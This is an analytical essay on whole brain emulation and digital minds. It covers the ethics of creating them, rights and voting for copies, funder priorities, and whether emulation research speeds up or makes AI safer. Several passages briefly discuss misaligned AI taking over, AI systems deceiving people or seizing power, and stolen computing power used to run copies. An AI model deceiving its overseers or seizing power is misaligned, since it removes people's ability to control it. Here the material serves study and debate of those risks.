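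Digital people add less to this argument than one might think from the figures. Even with only biological people, lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by one in 10^13 would give the same expected benefit of 10^10 lives. Anyone who accepts the reasoning should therefore give priority to avoiding such a catastrophe whether or not emulation is possible. Digital people matter more for judging which outcomes are good. If nearly everyone lived on servers, a civilisation that survived for a billion years but let server owners torture their residents could be worse than extinction.

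### Three objections

Many people distrust any argument in which a tiny probability of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. Nobody can distinguish a one in 10^28 chance of doing good from zero, or from an equal chance of doing harm, so people could claim that almost any project is the most important in the world.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says that others might act on a 0.1% chance that this is the most important century, but he isn't sure the same conclusions would follow from odds that low. His team acts on what he calls "a really good chance". That answers only part of the objection, because a single grant might still have very little chance of affecting what happens.

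A better reply is that some of this work is important even without counting astronomical numbers of future people. Suppose 1,000 researchers together reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each reduces it by one in 100,000, which would save an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today. This reply doesn't apply to work on the living conditions of digital people, because none exist yet. The case for that work depends on future people, though a population of billions would be enough to make it important.

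A second objection is that nobody can predict effects over millions of years. If a law protecting digital people had a 10% chance of being repealed each century, it would last ten centuries on average, a tiny fraction of the future Bostrom has in mind. Karnofsky replies that actions close to the transition have more predictable effects than earlier ones did, and that lock-in could make some of those effects last.

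That explains how an effect could last, but a funder also needs to know whether it would be good. A right to refuse work might protect digital people from exploitation, or it might help a misaligned AI gain power. If a project had a 51% chance of improving the future and a 49% chance of making it worse by the same amount, about 96% of its expected benefit would cancel out. If the funder had no idea which was more likely, multiplying by 10^38 wouldn't help them decide. Karnofsky accepts much of this. In *Call to Vigilance*, he declines to end his series with a call to action because it is often unclear which actions would help. He advises people to do whatever seems good under many assumptions and to prepare for better opportunities.

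The third objection concerns population ethics, the moral philosophy of creating people. Bostrom's calculation counts a happy life that never begins as a loss. On a "person-affecting" view, morality concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create 10^38 happy people wrongs nobody. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, reply that the strict version of this view has implausible results. For example, we would have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, because our choices also affect which people are born.

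Bostrom worked out the priorities a person-affecting view would imply. In an extinction, each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote would lose about 40 years of life. Preventing extinction is therefore very important on this view, but comparable to fighting poverty or disease. However, if some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the resources of other galaxies, getting there sooner also matters, because they could die of old age first. Uploading would then matter as a way for existing people to survive, even if creating new digital people had no value.

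Other philosophers hold the asymmetric view that we have no duty to create happy people but a strong duty not to create miserable ones. On that view, a large digital population is mainly a danger, and preventing abuse on servers is much more urgent than settling space. Shulman and Bostrom mention another version, in which we must create enough good lives to offset the bad ones.

The argument from numbers is therefore strongest for people who value creating happy lives, and weak for those who don't. But every view discussed here except the strictest person-affecting one gives some reason to protect future digital people from lives of suffering.

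### Which problems can wait for better AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against what they call the "all or nothing" view, which might lead even someone who accepts the argument from numbers to leave digital people for later. On this view, humans won't be making the rules if superintelligent AI is misaligned, and if it is aligned, it can help write better rules than anyone could today.

They agree that some work can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it much better, since the search would help only patients who needed treatment before then. But MacAskill and Moorhouse identify three situations in which people should act early:

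- The problem arrives before AI is able to solve it.
- The chance to solve it disappears before then, even if the problem itself arrives later.
- Early work would change how soon AI can help, what kind of advice it gives, or who can use it.

The second situation can arise in several ways. Early laws set precedents, and treaties take years to negotiate. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two countries with equal chances of dominating the world might each prefer a guaranteed half of the world's resources to a 50% chance of getting all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

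The table shows one way to apply the test to digital people.

| Issue | Settle early | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Basic protections for minds that might have experiences | A full legal code |
| Control of servers | Limits on any one group's power over AI and computing | Contract terms and guaranteed speeds |
| Copying and voting | A rule that copying can't multiply votes | How to represent copies that have grown apart |
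| Space settlement | A temporary halt to missions beyond the Solar System | How to divide the stars |

Legal status is the most mixed case. Emulated people will probably arrive after AI that could draft excellent laws for them. But AI systems with a plausible claim to moral status may arrive much earlier, and the law on those systems could set a precedent for emulated people. If courts decide in 2030 that a company owns every mind on its servers, a person emulated in 2038 might legally be property. By then, many companies would also have a financial reason to oppose changing the law.

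MacAskill and Moorhouse favour research into which rights would make sense, and suggest some candidates. Digital people might have the right to own property, make contracts and sue humans. They might also have a right to permanently leave some conditions, since an owner could otherwise reload an earlier copy of anyone who objected. Sentient minds should be able to express their interests accurately and refuse tasks for good reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't recommend granting as many rights as possible, because some rights could make an AI takeover easier.

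Control of servers is more urgent than the exact terms of a digital person's contract with her server company, which can wait as long as somebody other than the company can enforce them. A small group might take over a company or a country using AI far short of superintelligence. Better AI couldn't then restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. Competing companies and governments can agree on limits most easily now, while each still fears that another will win.

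Space settlement shows how acting early on one question can make it safe to defer others. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that defenders would have the advantage in a war over a star system, so whoever arrived first might keep it indefinitely. Settlement could also begin quickly, since by their calculation less than a minute of the Sun's output would be enough to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light. They suggest an agreement to send nothing beyond the Solar System without broad international consent. Rules on resources within the Solar System could take effect only after an agreed event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

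Even by Bostrom's estimate, a century's delay would forfeit 10^38 lives, only a ten-millionth of what a billion-year future could hold. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than 0.00001 percentage points. The harder problem is getting every country to wait. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

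### Votes and incomes for people who can be copied

Under a rule of one vote per digital person, whoever made the most copies would win elections. Suppose a country with 50 million voters gives a vote to one digital person, whose copies can also vote. If the number of digital people doubles every month, as in Hanson's em economy, they will outnumber the other voters after 26 months. At one doubling a year, it would take 26 years. The country has to settle the rule before copies can vote, because afterwards they would be voting on their own rights.

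Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves could share their voting power with the copies. If the accountant made nine copies, each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote. That seems fair at first, when they agree about almost everything, but twenty years later they may have different politics, families and jobs, and each would still have only a tenth of a neighbour's voting power. A law might then have to restore full votes, slowly enough that copying still wasn't a useful way to win an election.

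Public money raises a similar problem. Suppose a government divides $1 trillion a year equally among 100 million people, so each receives $10,000. If 900 million digital people join them, each person's share falls to $1,000, which a human can't live on but a cheap digital mind might. Dividing the money according to how much good it does could be even worse for humans. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

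*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources a "super-beneficiary". *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that the paper conflates two cases, a single being with an enormous claim and a large population whose ordinary claims add up. Limits on copying would help with a large population, but not with one mind that could experience a million times as much happiness as a human.

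Emulated people wouldn't cause either problem at first. At djbinder's price of $40,000 an hour, a $10,000 basic income would pay for 15 minutes of emulation, so an emulated person would benefit far less from the money than a biological human. Efficient AI systems with experiences could strain public budgets much sooner, which is another reason to write rules that cover all kinds of digital minds.

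Shulman and Bostrom think compromise could satisfy nearly everyone. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans received 0.01%, someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would get almost everything they hoped for. Humans would still be extremely rich. In a supercluster with 10^13 stars, their share would be a billion stars, or one for every eight people alive today.

Keeping such a deal would be harder than agreeing to it, because humans would be a small minority and would think more slowly than digital minds. One proposal is to create digital minds that want to uphold it. Designers could try this with a new mind, although Shulman and Bostrom recognise that choosing someone's preferences to secure their consent may be wrong. The approach would be less useful with a faithful emulation, who would already have the opinions of the person she was copied from.

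Emulated people also make special treatment for humans particularly hard to justify. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. An AI system might differ from humans in ways that justify different rules, but the emulated accountant differs from her original mainly in her hardware. Limits on copying could still be fair if they applied to everyone. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. In that case, governments would probably require permits, or make parents set aside enough money for each child.

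### What should a funder do first?

A funder could draw at least three priorities from all this: making AI safe, preparing institutions for digital minds, or keeping options open. A simple model helps to compare the first two. Let P be the probability that humans keep control of AI, and let Q be the fraction of the future's potential value that they would then achieve. If a misaligned takeover has no value, the expected value of the future is

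V = P × Q

Suppose P is 0.6 and Q is 0.2. Raising P by 0.01 adds 0.002 to V, while raising Q by 0.01 adds 0.006, so an improvement in institutions would be worth three times as much as an equal improvement in safety. With the two values swapped, the safety improvement would be worth three times as much. The model leaves out the resources each improvement would require, which could easily reverse the order.

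Putting safety first therefore makes most sense if a takeover is likely, if safety research can do much to prevent it, and, less obviously, if the people in control would use aligned AI wisely. Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* contrasts a "caution" frame, which treats haste and recklessness as the main danger, with a "competition" frame, which focuses on who develops PASTA. Safety research helps with the first concern, but a perfectly obedient AI could make the second worse.

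Preparing institutions is more worthwhile if digital minds are likely to arrive soon and early laws are likely to last. Almost nobody works on the problem, so a little money might also achieve a lot. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that current human norms won't always suit such minds. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a sceptical reply, finds even their propositions too conservative and human-centred, and compares them to an attempt to update the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world in which its basic concepts no longer apply. If that is right, a detailed charter written today would soon be useless. A few simple protections and some people with relevant expertise would be a better investment.

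The two priorities can also conflict. Concern for the welfare of AI systems might rule out some methods of testing and controlling them. But MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems able to pursue their goals openly would have less reason to deceive people or seize power.

Keeping options open is the best choice for someone who thinks the future is highly uncertain and that later decision-makers will be wiser. This approach favours temporary rules and avoids irreversible steps. A country can easily end a ten-year ban on votes for digital people, but it might never be able to take the vote away from a billion of them. However, some delays cause harm. If digital people already exist and have no rights, they could be abused throughout those ten years.

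For most funders, the strongest combination is probably safety research, limits on concentrated power and modest preparation for digital minds in general. None of these requires a confident forecast of emulation. Very little preparation needs to be specific to emulated people, and most of that can wait until researchers have emulated a mammal. One exception is MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion of banning attempts to simulate a living person without their consent. Adopting the ban now would have almost no downside, and enforcing it would be much harder after the first brain scan leaked.

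## Should emulation research be sped up, slowed down or left alone?

Speeding up emulation research could make AI safer if it produced emulated people before anyone built AGI, but more dangerous if it mainly taught AI developers how brains learn. Since most forecasters now expect AGI to come first, the case for speeding up the whole field is weak, although a few narrow projects may be worth funding.

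### Emulated people as a route to safer AI

Bostrom suggested that emulation might be a safer path to human-level machine intelligence, partly because an emulated person would start with the values of the person she was copied from, whereas AI developers can't be sure what goals their systems have. Another of his reasons, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* also takes from him, is that people have long experience of understanding other people. Benjamin Hilton's 2022 profile of the field for 80,000 Hours adds that emulation would give more warning than other AI, because researchers would very probably emulate a worm before a human.

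Salamon and Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* describes how emulated people might help make AGI safe. Suppose one country is four years ahead of its rival in a race to build AGI, as the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If it emulates its researchers first and runs them at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years to work on safety before the rival catches up. The country could also test each copy repeatedly before trusting it with anything important.

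Salamon and Shulman expected emulated researchers to build AGI, so society would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if AGI comes first, and emulation adds a 5% risk of its own. Developing emulation first lowers the total risk only if the emulated people reduce the risk from AGI to below about 16%.

Emulation still appealed to some people as a hedge, since it might work even if nobody learned to give AI good goals. But it would have to be ready in time, and Salamon was least certain about that. Better brain imaging and neuroscience would bring emulation closer, but they would also help engineers build AI that works like a brain. A workshop cited in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* ranked emulation as potentially the most valuable neuroscience-related approach to AI safety and the least feasible.

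The thousandfold speed now looks unrealistic too. djbinder estimates that early emulations could run at no more than about five times human speed. At that speed, they would do 20 years of work during a four-year lead, and a larger team of biological researchers could partly match that.

Djbinder also doubts that emulated people would be especially trustworthy. An inaccurate emulation might behave as if it were drunk or insane. Developers can inspect a language model's internal states in far more detail than anyone can inspect a living brain. Tests could catch many of the worst emulation errors, but they would be less useful for predicting how a sane, decent person would behave after waking up as software with thousands of copies and great power over the future.

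Some people propose gradually enhancing an emulated person until she becomes a superintelligence that still cares about humanity. Djbinder points out that making someone much smarter is a bigger intervention than any drug, and that everyone else would have to stop improving ordinary AI in the meantime. A more modest idea is to study an emulation as a working example of human values. But researchers can already learn about those values from interviews and from language models trained on human writing, neither of which requires a fatal brain scan.

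### A plan to upload people before 2040

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, gave a short talk on what he called "a concrete plan that might work to get human uploads before 2040", which assumed unlimited funding. He discussed the plan in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and an organiser who posts as jacobjacob. The hope was to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster, on the assumption that an uploaded human would be easier to trust than a language model.

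Davidad first argues that a scan might need to record only a neuron's membranes, its synapses and the proteins embedded in them, ignoring most of the cell's interior, including the chemical marks on its DNA. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so every other step must be electrical, and voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. The embedded proteins control the electrical signals, and davidad expects that at least dozens of kinds matter.

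His plan uses expansion microscopy, with a distinct coloured label for each kind of protein. The central nervous system has a volume of about 1.4 litres, which grows to 1.9 cubic metres if the tissue swells elevenfold in each direction. A microscope of the kind he has in mind covers 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so

1.9 ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds

Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. The organiser estimates that the whole project would take 15 years and cost about $500 billion, roughly 10,000 times what the field now receives in a year.

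The microscopes might turn out much cheaper. Sandberg notes that if the price fell by 20% with every doubling in the number built, the last of the 600,000 would cost 1.4% as much as the first. If the hypothetical microscope that would take 16,000 years per brain were used, 1,600 would be enough, costing $280 million to $400 million in total.

Davidad's cheaper alternative is to scan the expanded tissue with X-rays from particle accelerators. He estimates that 300 X-ray beamlines could do this in ten years for $3 billion if imaging became ten times faster. X-rays can distinguish only a few kinds of label, so this would work only if software could infer the proteins from the shapes of cells and synapses. His estimate is far more optimistic than djbinder's, which is millions of years at present speeds.

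The participants had serious doubts. Davidad was about 70% confident that labelling the membrane proteins would be an obstacle, and gave a 30% chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be one too. Sandberg worried more about the research process. If a simulation doesn't match living tissue, the error could be in the scan, the model, the recording or some mechanism nobody has thought of. A team might keep adjusting the model's settings until it fitted the data for the wrong reasons. Davidad suggested practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory, which can be recorded while alive and then scanned. But an organoid has no skills or memories to check afterwards.

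A reader also pointed out that the argument from reaction times covers quick responses but may not cover thinking for longer than five minutes, which could depend on slower changes in the synapses. The organiser recalled davidad saying that an upload might resemble H.M., a patient who couldn't form new memories. An uploaded safety researcher with that condition would have to start again every few minutes.

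Short-lived copies might still be useful if each could pass notes to the next. In a discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the post's author guesses how long an emulation would have to stay accurate for a large team of copies to solve the problem of dangerous AI. Thirty minutes probably wouldn't be enough, five or ten hours might be, and a month probably would be, though a month would require good rules for learning.

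Fifteen years from 2023 is 2038, and Metaculus forecasters expect the first general AI system by 2030. Even with full funding and no delays, the plan would probably produce its first uploaded researcher too late to help build AGI safely.

### How partial success could do harm

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a faithful human emulation would be very helpful to humanity, but warns of an earlier danger from "partial brain emulations", which reproduce some of the mechanisms that make human brains powerful. A partial emulation might not talk or think, and even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count.

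According to the post, researchers will understand some parts of the brain many years before others, because some parts are easier to reach and some mechanisms are simpler or act faster. Meanwhile, AI developers can combine the parts that are understood with ordinary machine learning and train the result to be useful, which is much easier than making it human. They would benefit at every stage, while the benefit for safety, a person with human values, would come only when the emulation was complete. The post estimates that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems in emulation would do harm.

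Suppose a team emulates a mouse, including how its cortex learns, as a test before moving on to larger animals. An AI company could copy the learning method, use it in a far larger simulated cortex and train that on whatever it chose. The result might be highly capable without having the motives of a mouse or a human.

The post finds some ways around this unconvincing. A project large enough to succeed would find it very hard to keep its discoveries secret for many years. Researchers could avoid studying how neurons learn, but their emulations would then stay accurate for perhaps a minute, and the post considers such emulations about as useful as existing language models.

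One commenter replies that the leaks hardly matter, because companies will build superintelligence without help from neuroscience if governments allow AI research, and can't use what they learn if governments ban it. The author answers that a ban would be harder to maintain if emulation laboratories kept discovering better ways for machines to learn. The author adds that emulated people would be useful only if they could do something AI couldn't, so researchers would have to put a new and powerful ability into a computer before they finished emulating a person. This is a good reply if there is a ban, but without one, AGI may arrive too soon for discoveries about the mouse cortex to make much difference.

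The history of AI suggests that emulation research would speed up AI only slightly. Djbinder argues that neuroscience has contributed little to AI in the past 15 years and almost nothing in the past five. The memo's central estimates are that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of annual world spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so spending $100 million on emulation would hasten AI by about a day, with a range of a few hours to four days.

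According to the post, the effect has been small so far because neuroscience hasn't progressed far enough to offer AI developers much. An average based on the past could therefore underestimate the effect of an unusually successful project. A project with a 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by a year would hasten it by 3.65 days on average, near the top of djbinder's range. The two positions are compatible, because most spending on emulation might achieve nothing while the rare successes did real harm.

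According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Randal Koene and Sandberg reached the more reassuring conclusion that emulation research might not help AI research much, because it doesn't have to depend on understanding the brain's algorithms. This argument is more convincing for scanning than for functionalisation, because an AI company would learn very little from a better microscope but might learn a great deal from the rules by which synapses store information.

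### Are connectomes an exception?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes a similar distinction in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He thinks the cortex and a few other regions run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem produce innate drives such as hunger and the social instincts behind compassion. He hopes scientists will understand the drives long before they understand the learning algorithms. If the learning algorithms come first, engineers could build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

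Byrnes thinks a connectome would help mostly with understanding the drives. A map of the cortex shows what one animal has learned, but gives only indirect evidence of how it learned. Scientists have also studied small pieces of cortex intensively for decades, so a map of the whole would add little about the learning method. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function, and Byrnes says researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would show researchers which groups to study first, though it wouldn't explain them.

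Byrnes made this case again in reply to the net-harm post. The two writers agree that a project to emulate whole humans would probably be harmful, but the post's author accepts the exception for connectomes only "a little bit", because a map of the whole brain includes the cortex and publishing it would probably make partial emulations easier to build. The author also distrusts the general argument that a larger gain in safety justifies speeding up AI slightly, because many people have made it and funders have repeatedly failed to notice when the gain was imaginary. Byrnes replies that this record is a reason to examine such claims sceptically, and that refusing any risk of speeding up AI would rule out nearly all published work on AI safety.

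The author and Byrnes disagree partly about what is achievable. The author hopes treaties and social pressure could delay AGI for a long time, which makes even a small leak harmful. Byrnes considers a long delay very unlikely and wants safety research to be as far along as possible when AGI arrives. But he expects even a basic human connectome no sooner than about 2040, so it would come too late to help if AGI arrived around 2030.

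A funder could avoid much of the disagreement by funding maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem but not the cortex. That would keep most of the benefit Byrnes describes, and it would be cheaper because those regions are a small part of the brain. Some of the concern would remain, since the same microscopes and software would work on the cortex.

### Stolen computers and sudden arrivals

Emulation could also cause conflict even if it didn't help AI developers. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them might be safer, because the first emulations would then be more numerous.

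This partly conflicts with Salamon and Shulman's hopes, because their 4,000 years of safety work require plentiful, very fast hardware. The same hardware would let a reckless government run an army of emulated people almost overnight. Slow hardware would make emulation less dangerous but also less useful for getting ahead of AI.

Eckersley and Sandberg think much of the risk depends on computer security. Emulation appears comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power. But if thieves can easily take it over, a group with a few emulated people could run many copies of them on other people's machines, and emulation would be more likely to upset the balance between countries. At first, the hardware requirements would offer some protection. A thief could copy a two-petabyte emulation over a ten-gigabit connection in under three weeks, but running it would take some 20,000 advanced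 chips, whose owners would notice the loss. That protection would shrink as emulation became cheaper.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend open research and open-source software if the computers running emulations can be made secure. If they can't, openness might make matters worse. The net-harm argument is a separate reason for caution, since AI companies can also use anything published openly. A reasonable compromise would be to publish security tools and methods for testing emulations, but to think harder before publishing rules for how neurons learn.

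### What would $100 million achieve?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how much investing in emulation before AGI would reduce existential risk. Djbinder sees no way emulations could help if AI development continues freely, because they would arrive too late and cost too much. The estimate therefore concerns a world where governments halt AI development long enough for researchers to emulate trusted people, with help from the AI that exists by then.

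djbinder first estimates how much time a $100 million investment in emulation research would save. If AGI is five years away, djbinder expects the field to receive $250 million worldwide before then. All that spending would bring emulation forward by only about a month, because AI could do the same work better and would soon make most of the results obsolete. The $100 million investment would account for roughly 30% of the effect, or 0.3 months. If AGI is ten years away, the whole field would save two months, but the investment would be a smaller part of the total, so it would again save about 0.3 months.

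Saving 0.3 months matters only if the moratorium collapses during exactly that period. Let h be the chance of collapse each month, T the months needed to build an emulation, and d the months saved. The chance that the moratorium lasts for T months is e^(−hT), and the chance that it then collapses within the next d months is about hd. The gain is therefore

h × d × e^(−hT)

The gain is small if the moratorium is very stable, because the emulations arrive in time anyway, or very fragile, because it collapses long before they are ready. The gain is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals d/(eT). With d = 0.3 and T = 12, that is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

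| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that saving 0.3 months matters |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

Djbinder uses 0.3%, since the timing is unlikely to be ideal. The memo then assumes a 10% chance that emulated people would be useful for safety at all, and a 10% chance that, if so, the political situation would allow a moratorium. In that world, having emulations before the moratorium collapsed would lower existential risk by ten percentage points, or 1,000 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). So

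0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points per $1 billion.

The next table varies two of the inputs, the timing and the chance that emulated people would be useful. The figures are in basis points per $1 billion.

| Chance that emulations are useful | Djbinder's timing (0.3%) | Best possible timing (0.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
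| 50% | 1.5 | 4.6 |

Even perfect timing only triples the result, while reasonable estimates of whether emulations would be useful could differ by a factor of fifty. The moratorium formula is the most elaborate part of the estimate, but the result depends much more on whether a copied person would be trustworthy and would do something that biological people with AI tools couldn't.

The time saved matters just as much. If $100 million saved three months instead of 0.3, the result would be ten times as high. In the memo, though, even $1 billion saves only half a month, because such a small field can't absorb much money quickly. That investment is worth 0.05 basis points per $1 billion, while a $10 million investment saves 0.15 months and is worth 1.5.

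Djbinder concludes that spending $100 million on emulation is probably not cost-effective. The comparison seems to be with other work on existential risk, because the benefit isn't tiny in absolute terms. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, reducing its probability by 0.03 basis points would save 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,000 each.

The same investment would also speed up AI by about a day. The memo calls this essentially negligible, but it may matter when the benefit is so small. If an extra year to prepare for AGI would lower existential risk by one percentage point, losing a day would raise it by about 0.27 basis points, nine times the benefit. The harm and benefit would be equal if an extra year lowered the risk by about 0.11 percentage points, and many people who worry about AI would put the figure higher. By the memo's own figures, the investment could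 easily do more harm than good. This result is fragile, because djbinder thinks the single most likely contribution of neuroscience to AI progress is zero.

### When the answer would change

The memo assumes that the moratorium begins once AI is good enough to help build an emulation in a year, but governments might stop AI earlier. If emulation then took 20 years and earlier research could shorten that by two, the greatest possible gain would be 24 months/(2.718 × 240 months), or 3.7%, four times djbinder's best case. Saving two years would probably cost much more than $100 million, but a long ban would give the field time to use the money. The commenter who dismissed the leaks favours banning AGI first and then funding emulation generously. The net-harm post's author objects that emulation research is AGI research, so the ban would have to cover its most dangerous parts.

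The estimate also leaves out benefits beyond the transition to superintelligence. Emulated people might take part in long deliberations about humanity's future, or provide a record of human values to check AI against. Nor does it account for the possible moral status of emulations, the harm they might cause later, or people's wish to escape death by uploading. Some of the neuroscience could also be useful sooner. A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that fast connections between brains and computers might arrive long before digital people and help with AI safety.

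80,000 Hours rates work on whole-brain emulation as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, and describes its review as exploratory. It is reasonably confident that research on governing emulation could be important, but unsure whether accelerating the technology would be good. It thinks the work could be extremely valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other AI and believes more research would make emulation substantially more likely to come first. That belief about the effect of more research now looks very hard to justify.

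For AI safety, it is better to leave most emulation research at its present pace. If it stopped, we would lose medical knowledge to prevent something that would probably speed up AI very little. Extra money could go to emulation governance and to mapping the brain regions that produce innate drives. Projects to discover how the cortex learns deserve the most caution, even though a working emulation would need that knowledge.
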